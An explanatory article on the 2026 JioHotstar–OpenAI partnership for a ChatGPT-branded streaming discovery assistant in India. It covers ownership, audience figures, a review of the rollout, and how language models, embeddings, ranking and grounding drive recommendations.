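# The JioHotstar and OpenAI Partnership on ChatGPT-Powered Content Discovery

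## What did JioHotstar and OpenAI announce in February 2026?

On 19 February 2026, JioHotstar, an Indian streaming service, and OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a partnership that would let viewers find programmes by asking for them in ordinary language. The details come from *JioHotstar Launches ChatGPT-Branded Conversational Streaming in India* (2026), a press release from JioStar, the company that runs JioHotstar.

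The plan had three parts. First, JioHotstar viewers would speak or type requests to an in-app assistant that runs on OpenAI's models and carries the ChatGPT name, and it would suggest titles. Second, they could ask the same assistant about scores, key moments and players during live sport. Third, people who asked ChatGPT itself for something to watch would get suggestions with links to JioHotstar titles. JioStar called this third part a "two-way integration", since OpenAI's technology goes into JioHotstar and JioHotstar's catalogue goes into ChatGPT.

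JioHotstar and OpenAI announced their partnership during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a meeting of governments and AI firms. The summit began as a forum on AI safety, but according to Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026), it had become a showcase for American technology companies announcing business in the region. On 18 February, a day before JioStar's release, OpenAI (2026) listed JioHotstar among eight recent Indian partners in a statement mostly about a much larger arrangement with the Tata Group.

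Accounts differ slightly on who first announced the partnership, though both could be true. Kanchwala (2026), in *JioHotstar Partners With OpenAI To Introduce ChatGPT-Powered Voice Search*, credited Mukesh Ambani, chairman of JioStar's controlling shareholder Reliance Industries, with announcing it at the summit. JioStar did not mention Ambani in its release and instead quoted its vice chairman, Uday Shankar.

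### JioStar and JioHotstar

Reliance and The Walt Disney Company formed JioStar on 14 November 2024 by combining most of their Indian media interests. JioStar's *Reliance and Disney Announce Completion of Transaction to Form Joint Venture* (2024) describes the deal. Viacom18, a Reliance subsidiary, moved its television channels and its streaming service JioCinema into Disney's Star India, which already had the streaming service Hotstar. Reliance added ₹11,500 crore in cash (about $1.4 billion; a crore is ten million). The deal valued the combined business at ₹70,352 crore (about $8.5 billion).

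Reliance controls JioStar. At closing, it held 16.34% directly, while Viacom18 held 46.82% and Disney held 36.84%. Reliance also owned 70.49% of Viacom18, giving it an economic interest in JioStar of about 49%, even before counting what it held through other group companies. Another 15.97% of Viacom18 belonged to Bodhi Tree Systems, an investment firm that Shankar founded with James Murdoch. Shankar, the partnership's chief advocate on the Indian side, therefore had a financial stake in JioStar as well as a position there. Disney remains an investor. Free Press Journal's *Disney’s India JV Loss Narrows To $44 Million* reports that Disney's loss from the venture fell to $44 million in the June 2026 quarter, from $50 million a year earlier.

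JioStar merged JioCinema and Disney+ Hotstar into JioHotstar on 14 February 2025, and the service announced the assistant on 19 February 2026. By then, JioStar said its library held more than 300,000 hours of content and included programmes in 19 languages, though that doesn't indicate how many languages the assistant understands.

JioStar also claimed an average of 450 million monthly users. A monthly user is usually defined as anyone who opens the service during a month, whether or not they pay, so this is not a count of subscribers. Other published totals differ because they cover different months. The 450 million matches the average for October to December 2025 in exchange4media's *JioStar posts Rs 8,010 cr revenue in Q3*. The average was 400 million in the previous quarter, according to Rediff's *JioStar Q2 Results*. It rose to 500 million for January to March 2026, according to Angel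 One's *Reliance Industries’s JioStar Reports ₹9,784 Crore Revenue, Strong Digital Growth* (2026). Outlook Business reported a further rise to 530 million for April to June, which Reliance attributed to viewing of the Indian Premier League (IPL), the annual cricket tournament.

Reliance Industries' *Media and Entertainment*, a chapter of its annual report, gives 451 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. Akash Ambani, who leads Reliance's media business, repeated that number to shareholders on 19 June, according to Free Press Journal's *Reliance Media Business Posts ₹34,917 Crore Revenue* (2026). The annual figure is consistent with the quarterly averages. If three quarters averaged 400, 450 and 500 million, April to June 2025 must have averaged about 454 million, and exchange4media described the 450 million as nearly level with that IPL-heavy quarter. Anyone quoting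 500 million in June 2026 was most likely using the January to March average, the newest available at the time. In October, Business Standard's *JioHotstar enters Middle East, North Africa in partnership with STARZPLAY* (2026) still gave "over 500 million".

All of these numbers come from the company. They measure the audience JioHotstar could offer the assistant to, not how many people have used it.

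### Search, recommendation and the language model

JioStar presented the assistant as a replacement for older ways of finding a programme, so it helps to know how those work.

Keyword search depends on labels. Every title in a catalogue carries some: its name, its actors and director, its genre, its language. The software keeps an index, much like the one at the back of a book, that lists for each word the titles bearing it. When a viewer types the name of an actor and the word "comedy", the software looks up both entries, keeps the titles that appear in each, and puts them in order, perhaps by popularity. This is quick and cheap, and it suits a viewer who already knows what they want. It does badly when the words in the request are not on any label. One of JioStar's sample requests comes from someone whose parents are visiting and who wants a title for everybody to watch together. No film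 has "parents are visiting" among its labels. (Many search engines now cope with misspellings and synonyms, so the contrast is softer in practice than the press release made it sound.)

Recommendations based on viewing history don't require a request from the viewer. The software compares what one account has watched with what millions of others have. If most people who finished two crime series went on to a third, the software puts the third on the home screen of an account that has finished the first two. This method picks up tastes that viewers would struggle to describe. But it has little data on new customers, it blends the habits of everyone who shares an account, and it can't detect that a viewer wants something different tonight because their parents are visiting.

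A language model works from the request itself. It is an AI system trained on enormous quantities of text, essentially by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Through this training, it comes to represent a great deal about how words relate to one another and to the situations people describe with them. From the sentence about visiting parents, such a model can infer that the title should suit two generations, that explicit scenes might be awkward, and that the parents may prefer a particular language. It can also generate follow-up questions. Its training doesn't give it a reliable, current list of what JioHotstar carries, so the service has to supply one.

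JioStar said that the assistant uses OpenAI's APIs, so it does not need to own or run such a model. Through an API, or application programming interface, JioHotstar's software sends a request to OpenAI's servers, where a model processes it and sends back an answer. OpenAI charges according to use. Other developers can buy access to a wide range of models in the same way. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, for example, introduces one model that holds a spoken conversation, another that translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13, and a third that transcribes speech as a person talks. This is not evidence that JioStar bought access to any of these models.

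ChatGPT is OpenAI's own consumer product. The JioHotstar assistant is a separate product that uses OpenAI's models through the API and carries the ChatGPT name, which is why the title of the release includes the phrase "ChatGPT-branded".

It is unclear from the announcement whether the assistant draws on a viewer's history as well as their request. Digital Watch's *Reliance and OpenAI bring AI search to JioHotstar* describes recommendations "shaped by their viewing patterns", which would mean that it does. JioStar repeatedly promised personalised suggestions in its release but never said they would use viewing history.

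### What the executives said

JioStar wanted the assistant to solve what it called the "what to watch" dilemma and "scroll fatigue", the weariness of moving through rows of titles without choosing one. It promised that the assistant would completely replace keyword-based discovery and suggest things that viewers "didn't yet know they were looking for". These were promotional claims for a new product, and JioStar gave no figures on how long its viewers spend looking, how often their searches fail, or how many give up and close the app.

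In the release, Shankar said AI disrupts every stage of the media business, from conceiving a programme to earning money from it, and that viewers would be able to discover and "even curate" content by voice. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive for applications, argued that people had consumed entertainment passively and that AI changes this by letting viewers move between watching and asking questions. Simo gave live sport as much prominence as films and series. This makes sense for a service that draws its largest audiences for cricket, though answering a question about a match in progress is a quite different technical problem from responding to a request for a film.

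Shankar also held a public conversation at the summit with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The trade site Indian Television Dot Com published excerpts in *JioHotstar and OpenAI partner to bring ChatGPT-powered personalised content* (2026). Shankar's comments there are hard to square with the press release. He argued that talk of content overload was mostly noise, and that a country as varied as India has too little programming that reflects its regions and cultures. He looked forward to technology adapting stories to each person's taste, which goes well beyond helping people find programmes and into how programmes are made.

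The release described the problem as the difficulty of choosing from a vast library, while Shankar complained on stage of scarcity. Both problems can affect the same viewer. Someone who wants a recent thriller in one of India's smaller languages may scroll past thousands of hours in Hindi and English and find almost nothing suitable. A good assistant would spare that viewer the scrolling, but it could not add thrillers to the library. Shankar seems to expect cheaper production to help fill that gap. In a separate speech at the summit, covered in exchange4media's *AI can make India the creative capital of the world* (2026), he said that AI was lowering the infrastructure costs that had long held Indian media back.

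Altman's published remarks were more general, and he gave no details about how the assistant would work. He praised the country's energy and its sense of "going all in on AI", and said that safety and sharing the benefits widely both had to be taken seriously. The excerpts contain no commercial terms.

### What the companies left out

JioStar's release does not include a price or indicate which company pays the other, or for what. JioStar also did not say how long the agreement runs or whether it is exclusive. Exclusivity could matter a good deal to rivals. Another Indian streaming service can buy access to OpenAI's models through the same API unless a contract prevents it, and could reasonably want its own titles to appear when people ask ChatGPT what to watch.

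In its annual report, Reliance Industries mentioned the "strategic partnership with OpenAI" in part of one sentence, as an example of its investment in AI, but disclosed no terms.

JioStar also did not name the model, referring only to "OpenAI’s advanced AI models", and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have been more specific. OpenAI sells models that differ widely in speed, price and ability, so outsiders cannot look up test results for the one JioHotstar uses. Even if JioStar had named a model in February, it might have changed by now, since a company that uses an API can switch models without telling its customers.

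JioStar gave no dates, saying only that the rollout would start with "select experiences" and expand in phases across live and on-demand programming. The most specific timing came from Sharma's Variety India article, *JioHotstar, OpenAI partner for ‘conversational streaming’*, which reported a rollout over "the next few weeks" and said the feature was already live in English and Hindi.

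## What can viewers do with the assistant, and where is it available?

Viewers in India can use the assistant in JioHotstar's mobile app, in Hindi and English. As of early December 2026, there is little firm evidence that it is available in other languages, on other devices or in other countries.

Sources disagree on when the assistant launched. Sharma described it as live when reporting the February announcement, and Business Today (2026) also dated the start of the rollout to February. But trade sites reported an April launch under the name Conversational Voice Discovery. Indian Broadcasting World's *JioHotstar brings voice-led search with OpenAI partnership* (2026), for example, appeared on 16 April. JioStar had said it would expand the assistant in phases, so some viewers probably had it in February and many more by mid-April.

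### One request from start to finish

Business Today used the assistant for two days in April and described the interface. A ChatGPT icon sits at the bottom of the app, next to the tabs for TV, movies and sports. Tapping it opens a screen that looks like Voice Mode, the feature in OpenAI's own app for talking to ChatGPT aloud. The viewer can speak, or tap a keyboard icon on the left to type.

When a viewer asks for a romantic comedy, a blue light animation plays, and then a list of titles appears. The assistant also offers to refine the request with more romance, more comedy, or an even balance of the two. These options are the most obvious difference from a search box, where a viewer who dislikes the results has to come up with a new query. Tapping a title opens it in JioHotstar.

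Below the results, a notice warns that AI can be inaccurate and tells viewers to check critical information. Viewers can rate the answer with thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. The warning matters more when someone asks for a score, or whether a film is suitable for a young child, than when they ask for a romantic comedy, where a poor suggestion does little harm.

Most people seem to speak rather than type. In June, JioHotstar said at APOS, a media industry conference, that more than 60% of users choose voice when both options are available, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *JioHotstar details AI, voice and commerce strategy at APOS 2026* (2026). The layout may partly explain this, since typing takes an extra tap. The figure is also only a percentage, and doesn't show how many people had used the assistant or how often they came back to it.

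### Business Today's test

Business Today gave the assistant a mostly favourable review, finding it easy to reach and smooth to use. It said viewers could ask for titles by actor, genre, mood or category. The assistant answered with titles that JioHotstar carries, so viewers could start watching straight away. Business Today said the assistant could also provide information from live sports matches, and concluded that the feature may help people who are unsure what to watch.

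It also found that the assistant sometimes misread prompts in Hindi, one of only two languages reported as live. The assistant also sometimes said it couldn't handle a request and prompted the user to "Continue on ChatGPT".

Business Today didn't say which requests led to these refusals. If people were asking for help with homework or travel plans, it is sensible to send them elsewhere, since JioHotstar has little reason to pay for those answers. Refusing ordinary requests for something to watch would be a more serious failure. Business Today mentioned the refusals in the same sentence as the Hindi errors, which might mean that Hindi prompts caused them, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

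The test was also very small. Business Today did not report how many prompts it tried or how many failed, or compare the assistant with JioHotstar's ordinary search. It said it had not yet tested the feature across different languages, so its article provides no evidence about Indian languages other than Hindi, such as Tamil, Telugu and Bengali.

Some of Business Today's examples may not be test results. It gave three prompts in full: a request for a crime series with a strong female lead that is not too violent, a question about the current top scorer, and a request to see the last wicket again. All three also appear in coverage based on JioHotstar's publicity, so Business Today may have tried them and found that they worked, or it may have repeated what the company said the assistant could do. Its journalists seem more likely to have typed the romantic comedy request themselves, because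 they described the specific follow-up suggestions that came back.

Four of the articles should probably count as one source, the company itself. They all include the same Hindi-English sample prompt, "Koi light-hearted comedy dikhao" (show me some light-hearted comedy). They are Indian Broadcasting World's April article, Digital Terminal's *JioHotstar Launches ChatGPT Powered AI Feature*, Agency Reporter's *JioHotstar Partners with OpenAI to Bring Conversational AI to India's Streaming Landscape*, and *Talk to your telly*, from the trade site Indian Television Dot Com. Agency Reporter also added a disclaimer that it had not verified the information, which came from a press release.

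According to the publicity text that Agency Reporter carried, the assistant processes Hindi prompts as accurately as English ones, and viewers can switch between the two languages mid-conversation with no loss of quality. Business Today's experience contradicts the first claim, at least for some prompts. Business Today didn't say whether it had tried mixing the languages.

No other hands-on test or systematic collection of user reports appears to have come out by early December 2026. Business Today's two-day test in April is therefore still the best independent evidence of how the assistant behaves, though JioStar could have changed the assistant a great deal since then.

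### What has arrived since February

Later accounts of the assistant are narrower than JioStar's broad February promises, most clearly on languages. JioStar promised conversation in "multiple languages" without naming any. In June, Akash Ambani told shareholders that the assistant recognises Indian accents and regional languages, according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026). In India, "regional languages" usually means languages other than Hindi and English, so the assistant could have gained languages after April. But Ambani didn't name any either, and no independent report seems to confirm that the assistant works in a third language.

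| Feature | JioStar's position on 19 February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | "Multiple languages", unnamed | Hindi and English in April; unnamed "regional languages" in June, according to Reliance Industries |
| Phones | JioHotstar runs on Android and iOS | Working in the mobile app by 10 April, when Business Today reported its test |
| Web | JioHotstar runs on the web | Mobile app only in April, according to *Talk to your telly* |
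| Connected TVs | No specific promise | "Expected in later phases" in April, according to *Talk to your telly*; no confirmed launch by December |
| Live sport | Scores, key moments, player highlights and more | Available in April, according to Business Today, which gave no measure of accuracy |
| Keyword search | The assistant "completely replaces" it | An addition to existing navigation, according to Digital Terminal; the app still had its usual tabs in April |

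The claim about keyword search was the boldest of these, and the company soon softened it in its publicity. Digital Terminal, in an article that closely follows the April press material, described the assistant as a layer "alongside existing navigation". Keeping both is probably better for viewers, since keyword search is still the quicker way to find a series they can name.

Live sport is harder to assess. The publicity promised that a viewer could ask to see the last wicket again, which might mean that the assistant plays a clip. Business Today repeated that prompt but said only that the assistant would provide "the required information". It isn't clear from the article whether the assistant finds and plays the video or only tells the viewer how the batter got out.

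### Does it work on televisions?

The assistant probably doesn't run on televisions yet, although the evidence is several months old. JioStar's February release ends by listing Android, iOS and the web as the places to use JioHotstar, but that list is inconclusive. It describes the whole service rather than the assistant, and it is incomplete, because Ambani said in June that the JioHotstar app is available on 99% of India's connected TVs (televisions that stream over the internet, directly or through an attached device).

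According to *Talk to your telly*, the assistant was available only in the mobile app in April, with televisions to follow later. In its annual report, Reliance Industries planned to use voice, interactivity and vertical video to set its mobile offering apart, and it treated growth on connected TVs as a separate goal. This suggests that the company sees the assistant mainly as a phone feature, though it doesn't rule out voice on televisions.

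The lack of television support is a significant gap, since India had 68 million connected-TV households in 2025, according to industry figures in the same annual report. These households might benefit from spoken requests more than phone users do, because typing with a remote control is slow. JioStar's example of a family looking for something to watch with visiting parents also seems to suit a television better than a phone. For now, such a family would have to ask on a phone and then find the title on the television.

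### JioHotstar links inside ChatGPT

The promised links from ChatGPT to JioHotstar titles could reach a large audience. TechCrunch's *OpenAI, Reliance partner to add AI search to JioHotstar* put ChatGPT's weekly users in India at more than 100 million.

TechCrunch described the planned links as "deep links". A deep link opens the page for a particular film, series or match, inside the app if the viewer has installed it, so the viewer doesn't have to search for the title again from the service's home page. The viewer may still have to sign in or pay before watching.

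ChatGPT could obtain these links in several ways, the simplest being web search. It can look up public web pages, including JioHotstar's, while composing an answer and link to the ones it uses. This requires no partnership, so a JioHotstar link in a ChatGPT answer wouldn't by itself show that the promised integration had launched.

JioStar could also give OpenAI a file of its catalogue, with a link for each title. ChatGPT would search this file when someone asked for something to watch. If JioStar kept it up to date, the file should be more reliable than web search for identifying titles that have left the service.

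A third option is an app that runs inside ChatGPT. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps from other companies in October 2025. Each company describes what its app can do, such as searching a catalogue. When a user's request fits that description, ChatGPT sends a query to the company's server, which returns matching titles, pictures and links. ChatGPT can then show them in the conversation, sometimes as a row of cards. An app could let JioStar check its live catalogue for every request, but users might have to connect the app or call it up by name.

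JioStar and OpenAI do not appear to have said which method they chose, and it is unclear whether the links have launched. JioStar wrote in February that the companies "will introduce" the new experiences, and TechCrunch also reported a plan. But Deccan Chronicle's *ChatGPT to Recommend Streaming Links from JioHotstar for Users Searching Entertainment Content*, covering the same announcement, said that ChatGPT "will now" share the links. By April, the text in Agency Reporter described them in the present tense, as though they already worked.

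The change of tense might reflect a launch between February and April, or it might be loose writing. None of these articles describes anyone asking ChatGPT for a film and receiving a JioHotstar link. When Ambani listed the year's AI launches for shareholders in June, he included the assistant in the JioHotstar app but not the links in ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, there still seems to be no independent confirmation that the links have launched.

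There is better evidence of traffic in the opposite direction, from JioHotstar to ChatGPT. Business Today saw a "Continue on ChatGPT" prompt for JioHotstar's viewers, but did not say whether the viewer's request carries over or has to be repeated.

### The versions outside India

JioHotstar launched in the UK, Canada and Singapore on 2 September 2026. BollySpice's *JioHotstar Launches Globally, a New Streaming for the UK, Canada and Singapore* (2026) is a long announcement that covers live voting on the reality show *Bigg Boss*, personalised recommendations, quarterly subscriptions and a simpler way for Android users to pay. It does not mention the assistant, ChatGPT or OpenAI.

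The announcement doesn't mention the assistant, most likely because the assistant was not part of the launch in those three countries, though the omission isn't proof. Amit Malhotra, JioStar's head of international business, argued in the announcement that streaming services should rethink how audiences discover programmes, not just compete on the size of their catalogues, and a ChatGPT-branded assistant would have been the obvious example.

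The international catalogue is also smaller, with more than 160,000 hours of programming compared with over 300,000 in India. If JioStar extends the assistant or the ChatGPT links abroad, it will have to match suggestions to the viewer's country to avoid recommending titles that aren't available there.

In October, JioHotstar entered the Middle East and North Africa through a partnership with the streaming service STARZPLAY. It is unclear whether viewers there can use the assistant.

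### AI Snapshot is a different feature

At the June shareholder meeting, Reliance also presented AI Snapshot, another personalised AI feature. It recaps what has already happened, while the assistant helps viewers choose a programme or answers questions about a match. Ambani called AI Snapshot a "personalised story engine" that joins key moments into a narrative on the viewer's screen. Business Today's *Reliance AGM 2026* (2026) reported his argument that such technology would make watching more time-efficient.

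Ambani listed the assistant among the features JioHotstar had launched, but he presented AI Snapshot as planned for the future and gave no release date. He did not say whether AI Snapshot would use OpenAI's models.

At Reliance's annual general meeting in August 2025, almost six months before the OpenAI announcement, Ambani introduced RIYA, a voice search assistant for JioHotstar, according to Storyboard18's *RIL AGM 2025* (2025). JioStar did not mention it in its February release, and it is unclear whether the ChatGPT-branded assistant replaced RIYA or builds on the same work.

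## How does a spoken request become a list of titles?

JioStar has disclosed that the assistant sends a user's request to OpenAI's models and returns titles from JioHotstar's catalogue, but it does not appear to have published the steps in between.

JioHotstar (2026) has described some of its other systems on its engineering blog, explaining in March how it routes video traffic during big cricket matches and how it rebuilt ad playback on Android. According to InfoQ's *JioHotstar Explains the Distributed Engineering Behind Personalized Ad Requests at Streaming Scale* (2026), its software applies targeting rules to thousands of candidate ads and picks a few for each 30-second break within 100 milliseconds. Suggesting films is a similar problem because the software must also narrow a large pool to a few items very quickly. JioStar therefore has relevant experience, though this isn't evidence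 of how it built the assistant.

The best hint about the assistant itself came from the APOS conference in June, where Bharath Ram, JioStar's chief product officer, described JAMS, a "video intelligence layer" that makes JioHotstar's library machine-readable. JAMS records what happens in every scene, according to AdTech Today's *JioHotstar Outlines the Next Chapter of Streaming at APOS 2026* (2026). Vijay Seshadri, the company's chief architect, said this kind of processing could power semantic search, which matches titles to a request by meaning rather than by exact words. Marketing Mind quotes Seshadri linking this to content discovery, which he and Ram had just discussed in connection with OpenAI. The assistant may therefore search descriptions that JAMS generates from the video, but Seshadri's published remarks don't make clear whether it already does or JioStar only plans for it to.

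Other companies have published far more about their systems than JioHotstar has. Many of these systems interpret the request, find candidates, rank them, check them, and then reply. JioHotstar's design could differ at any of these steps.

### Turning speech into search instructions

JioStar's full request about visiting parents is "My parents are visiting, suggest something we can all watch together." In the usual design, the app sends the recording to a speech recognition model, which converts it to text. (Some newer models process the audio directly and don't need a separate transcript.) Transcription mistakes affect every later step and are more common in some languages and accents than in others.

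A language model then converts the sentence into instructions that catalogue software can use. For this request, it might record an audience of two generations, a light mood and little violence, and leave the language and running time blank.

The viewer said only that their parents are there and that everyone should be able to watch. The rest is inference, and it could easily be wrong, since plenty of parents enjoy violent thrillers. The designers therefore have to decide which instructions are requirements and which are preferences. A requirement removes every title that fails it, while a preference only moves those titles down the list. It would be safer to treat "not violent" as a preference here, or to ask the viewer.

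Other requests are stricter. The second example in JioStar's February release comes from twins who "only watch movies about identical twins". The word "only" makes this a requirement, so recommending a film about two brothers of different ages would be a failure.

The model also needs the earlier parts of the conversation. If the viewer taps "more comedy" after seeing the first suggestions, the software has to send the original request along with the new one. Otherwise, the next list might be funny but unsuitable for the parents.

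### Finding titles with a similar meaning

The service now has to search its catalogue. Keyword search can handle facts such as an actor's name, but most recent systems use embeddings for vaguer requests like this one.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, such as a request or a synopsis. An embedding model is trained on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search and the result people chose, so that matching texts get similar numbers and unrelated texts get different ones. The service can compute an embedding for every title in advance, so it needs to compute only one more for each request.

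To illustrate the comparison, suppose three numbers, each from 0 to 1, measure how family-friendly, funny and violent something is.

| | Family | Comedy | Violence | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Family comedy | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Thriller | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a request r and a title t, the formula is:

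cosine similarity = (r · t) / (|r| × |t|)

The top half, r · t, means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the family comedy, this is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.93. The bottom half is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The request has a length of about 0.990 and the comedy about 0.949, so their similarity is 0.93 / (0.990 × 0.949), or about 0.99. For the thriller, it is 0.39 / (0.990 × 0.970), or about 0.41.

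Dividing by the lengths prevents a title from scoring well just because all its numbers are large. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and individual numbers rarely have a meaning as clear as "comedy". The calculation is the same, but people can't tell from the numbers why two titles are close together.

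If each item in JioHotstar's 300,000-hour catalogue were an hour long, there would be about 300,000 embeddings, and a single server could compare a request with all of them in a fraction of a second. When many people search at once, services usually save computing power by using an approximate search, which checks only the most promising parts of the catalogue and occasionally misses a good match.

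One weakness of this method is that it can handle negation badly. The publicity that Agency Reporter carried includes a request for "Something dramatic but not emotionally exhausting". An embedding of the whole request might be close to those of exhausting dramas, because the request mentions exhaustion. This is one reason to have a language model separate what the viewer wants from what they want to avoid before the search begins.

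The search also returns the closest titles when none of them fit the request. If JioHotstar had no films about identical twins, the search would return other titles unless another step rejected them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes such a step in the sports search that Amazon's Prime Video streaming service introduced in 2024. An embedding search first gathers possible events, and a second model then classifies each one as relevant or not.

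Finally, the quality of the catalogue's descriptions limits the quality of the results. In *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for OTT Streaming Services*, a student project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Purnomo notes that catalogue records are often sparse, unevenly translated and mostly in English. A two-line synopsis might not mention that the heroes are twins, or that the third act is too gruesome for family viewing. Scene-by-scene records like those JAMS produces could help a great deal.

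### Ranking the candidates

The search might return a few hundred titles, but the viewer will probably look at fewer than ten. A ranking step orders the titles, often by combining how well each one fits the request with how well it fits the account's viewing history.

Suppose the account in the example belongs to someone who watches thrillers most nights. Based on that history, the thriller scores 0.9 and the family comedy only 0.2. If the service gives similarity a weight of 0.7 and history a weight of 0.3, the totals are:

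Family comedy: (0.7 × 0.990) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.75

Thriller: (0.7 × 0.406) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.55

The comedy still ranks first, which is surely right when the parents are visiting, but only if similarity has a weight of more than about 0.55. With the two scores weighted equally, the thriller would rank first, by 0.65 to 0.60.

A fixed weight is therefore risky, because viewing history should matter less when a viewer describes an unusual occasion and more when they ask for "something good". Large services generally train a model to combine many signals instead of choosing two weights by hand, but history and the request can still conflict. JioStar has not said how the assistant handles this conflict, or whether it uses viewing history at all.

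### Checking rights and age ratings

The service has to check that the viewer can play each matched title. It must still hold the rights, those rights must cover the viewer's country, and the title's age rating must suit the profile. The service may also check whether the viewer's subscription includes the title. Ordinary software can look up these facts in a database, so there is no good reason to let a language model guess them.

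Purnomo's design applies these checks during the embedding search, so unavailable titles never reach the ranking step. If the software checked only after retrieving ten titles, and eight were unavailable, the viewer would get two suggestions, even if the eleventh and twelfth titles were available.

An age rating is only a rough guide for the family in the example. It might exclude the most explicit films, but two adults and their parents can legally watch almost anything together, and their main concern is avoiding embarrassment.

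The software then sends the remaining titles and their catalogue records back to the language model, which writes the reply and perhaps suggests ways to narrow the list. The app can take the pictures and links directly from the catalogue instead of the model's text, so a small error in the model's version of a title wouldn't break a link.

### Stopping the model from inventing titles

A simpler design would skip the search and ask a language model what to watch. The model's answer would probably be fluent and sensible, but some of the titles might not be on JioHotstar.

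A model's training text ends at a particular date, while services continually gain and lose rights to titles. The model may also combine real names into a film that doesn't exist. *Rank-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training conversational recommenders, gives "The Divergent Series (2014)" as an example of an out-of-catalogue or hallucinated item. This is the name of a real film series, not of a single film, but the generated entry still includes keywords and a plausible plot.

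The remedy is grounding, which means making the model answer from supplied records instead of memory. The simplest way is to put a list of titles in the prompt and tell the model to choose only from it. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) used this method with shuffled lists of candidates and, in one setting, a full catalogue of 6,924 films. A list that long makes every request slow and expensive, so a commercial service would normally search first and supply only the best few dozen titles.

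A model can still fail to follow an instruction, so a firmer control is worth adding. The software can give each candidate an identification number, prompt the model to return numbers, and discard any that aren't on the list. OpenAI's API also lets developers restrict part of an answer to a fixed set of values, which would prevent the model from returning an unlisted number.

Spotify built the restriction into NEO, a single model that handles both search and recommendation for a catalogue of more than 10 million items, including podcasts and audiobooks (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning*). Each item has a short code derived from its embedding. The first part of the code represents a broad area of meaning, and later parts narrow it down, so similar items have similar codes. The researchers added the codes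 to an existing model's vocabulary and trained it first to translate between codes and descriptions, then to carry out tasks such as search and recommendation.

NEO writes ordinary text freely, but when it starts an item code, the software blocks any continuation that doesn't lead to a real item in the catalogue. In tests on past data, NEO outperformed models that Spotify had built for the individual tasks. The paper doesn't report a trial with live users.

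Grounding can guarantee that a suggested film exists and that the service carries it, provided the catalogue records are up to date, but not that the film suits the request. The model could also describe a real title wrongly, for instance by calling a bloody film "gentle", and a check on identification numbers wouldn't catch this.

### How Netflix and Meta divide the work

Companies differ in how much of the job they give a language model. Netflix has tested using one to do its ranking, while Meta uses language models for some steps and keeps conventional ranking software for others.

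Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) explain in *GenRec* that unmodified language models make poor recommenders for Netflix. These models favour globally popular titles, invent titles that Netflix doesn't carry, overlook business rules and do little to personalise their suggestions. The team therefore trained an open-source model in two phases, first to learn about Netflix's catalogue and its members' general behaviour, and then to rank titles using records of what members went on to watch.

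GenRec first turns a member's history into text. It keeps details of long viewing sessions and thumbs-up ratings, summarizes binge-watching, and drops very short plays. Cutting this text from about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to about 1,700 reduced the cost of running the model to about a third, with almost no loss of ranking quality.

The model reads the text and condenses it into one list of numbers representing the member's tastes and current situation. Each title has its own list, and a final layer combines the two lists into a score. This resembles the comparison in the family comedy example, except that the model learns the numbers and the scoring together. It scores the whole catalogue in a single pass, which is much faster than writing out titles one word at a time. Only titles in the catalogue receive scores, so the model can't recommend an invented one.

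GenRec's scores reflect more than what a member is most likely to play next. During training, Netflix gave extra weight to viewing that seemed to bring members back or lead them to explore more of the catalogue. It also adjusted the balance between films, series, games and other formats to meet business goals. Members see a single ordered list, so they can't tell how much of the order comes from their tastes and how much from Netflix's priorities.

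The second phase of training also must be repeated often, because new titles arrive and tastes change. This phase improved ranking on past data by about 35–50% over a fresh first-phase model. The advantage grew to about 80% after two weeks, as the first-phase model went out of date. In a four-week live test, GenRec beat Netflix's existing ranker by 0.006% on the main measure, a tiny but statistically significant gain.

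Meta's system chooses videos for a television home screen. In *An LLM-powered Agentic Recommendation System for Connected TV Content Discovery*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that language models still fall short of conventional software at retrieving items efficiently, matching individual tastes and working at large scale. Their system uses a language model to decide what topics might interest someone, which is where the model's general knowledge is most useful.

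The process begins with a short written summary of the viewer's interests, recent activity, location and the date, along with current events. A large language model uses this to propose topics, such as highlights from a basketball tournament. Two safety filters check the topics, using a list of sensitive subjects and a model that detects high-risk content. For each topic, a smaller language model and other search tools find matching videos. Conventional ranking software then cuts these to a few hundred and orders them by predicted watch time, likes and shares. Finally, a language model orders the topics.

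The Netflix and Meta papers contradict each other less than they appear to. Netflix got its result by retraining a model extensively on its own data, and researchers at both companies agree that a general-purpose model is not enough. Both systems differ somewhat from JioHotstar's assistant because they mainly predict what people want before they ask, so the papers are better evidence about ranking than about conversation.

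JioStar's position is probably closer to Meta's. A company that uses OpenAI's models through the API can't add its own scoring layer inside them the way Netflix did with its model. The most practical design would have OpenAI's model interpret the request and write the reply, while JioHotstar's own software searches and ranks the catalogue. De Nadai and colleagues point out that connecting separate tools like this is complicated to manage, adds delay, and makes it harder to train the whole system together. But this design would let JioStar change its ranking without retraining a language model, and switch models without rebuilding its catalogue search.

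### Answering quickly enough

A television home screen has to appear within hundreds of milliseconds, and even a small language model can take that long to run. To avoid this delay, Meta's system shows stored results when someone opens the screen, then runs the language models in the background to update them for the next visit.

A spoken request is harder to prepare for because its content isn't known in advance. The service has to transcribe the speech, interpret the request, search the catalogue, rank the results and write a reply while the viewer waits. People may tolerate a longer delay after asking a question than after turning on a television, but probably not much longer.

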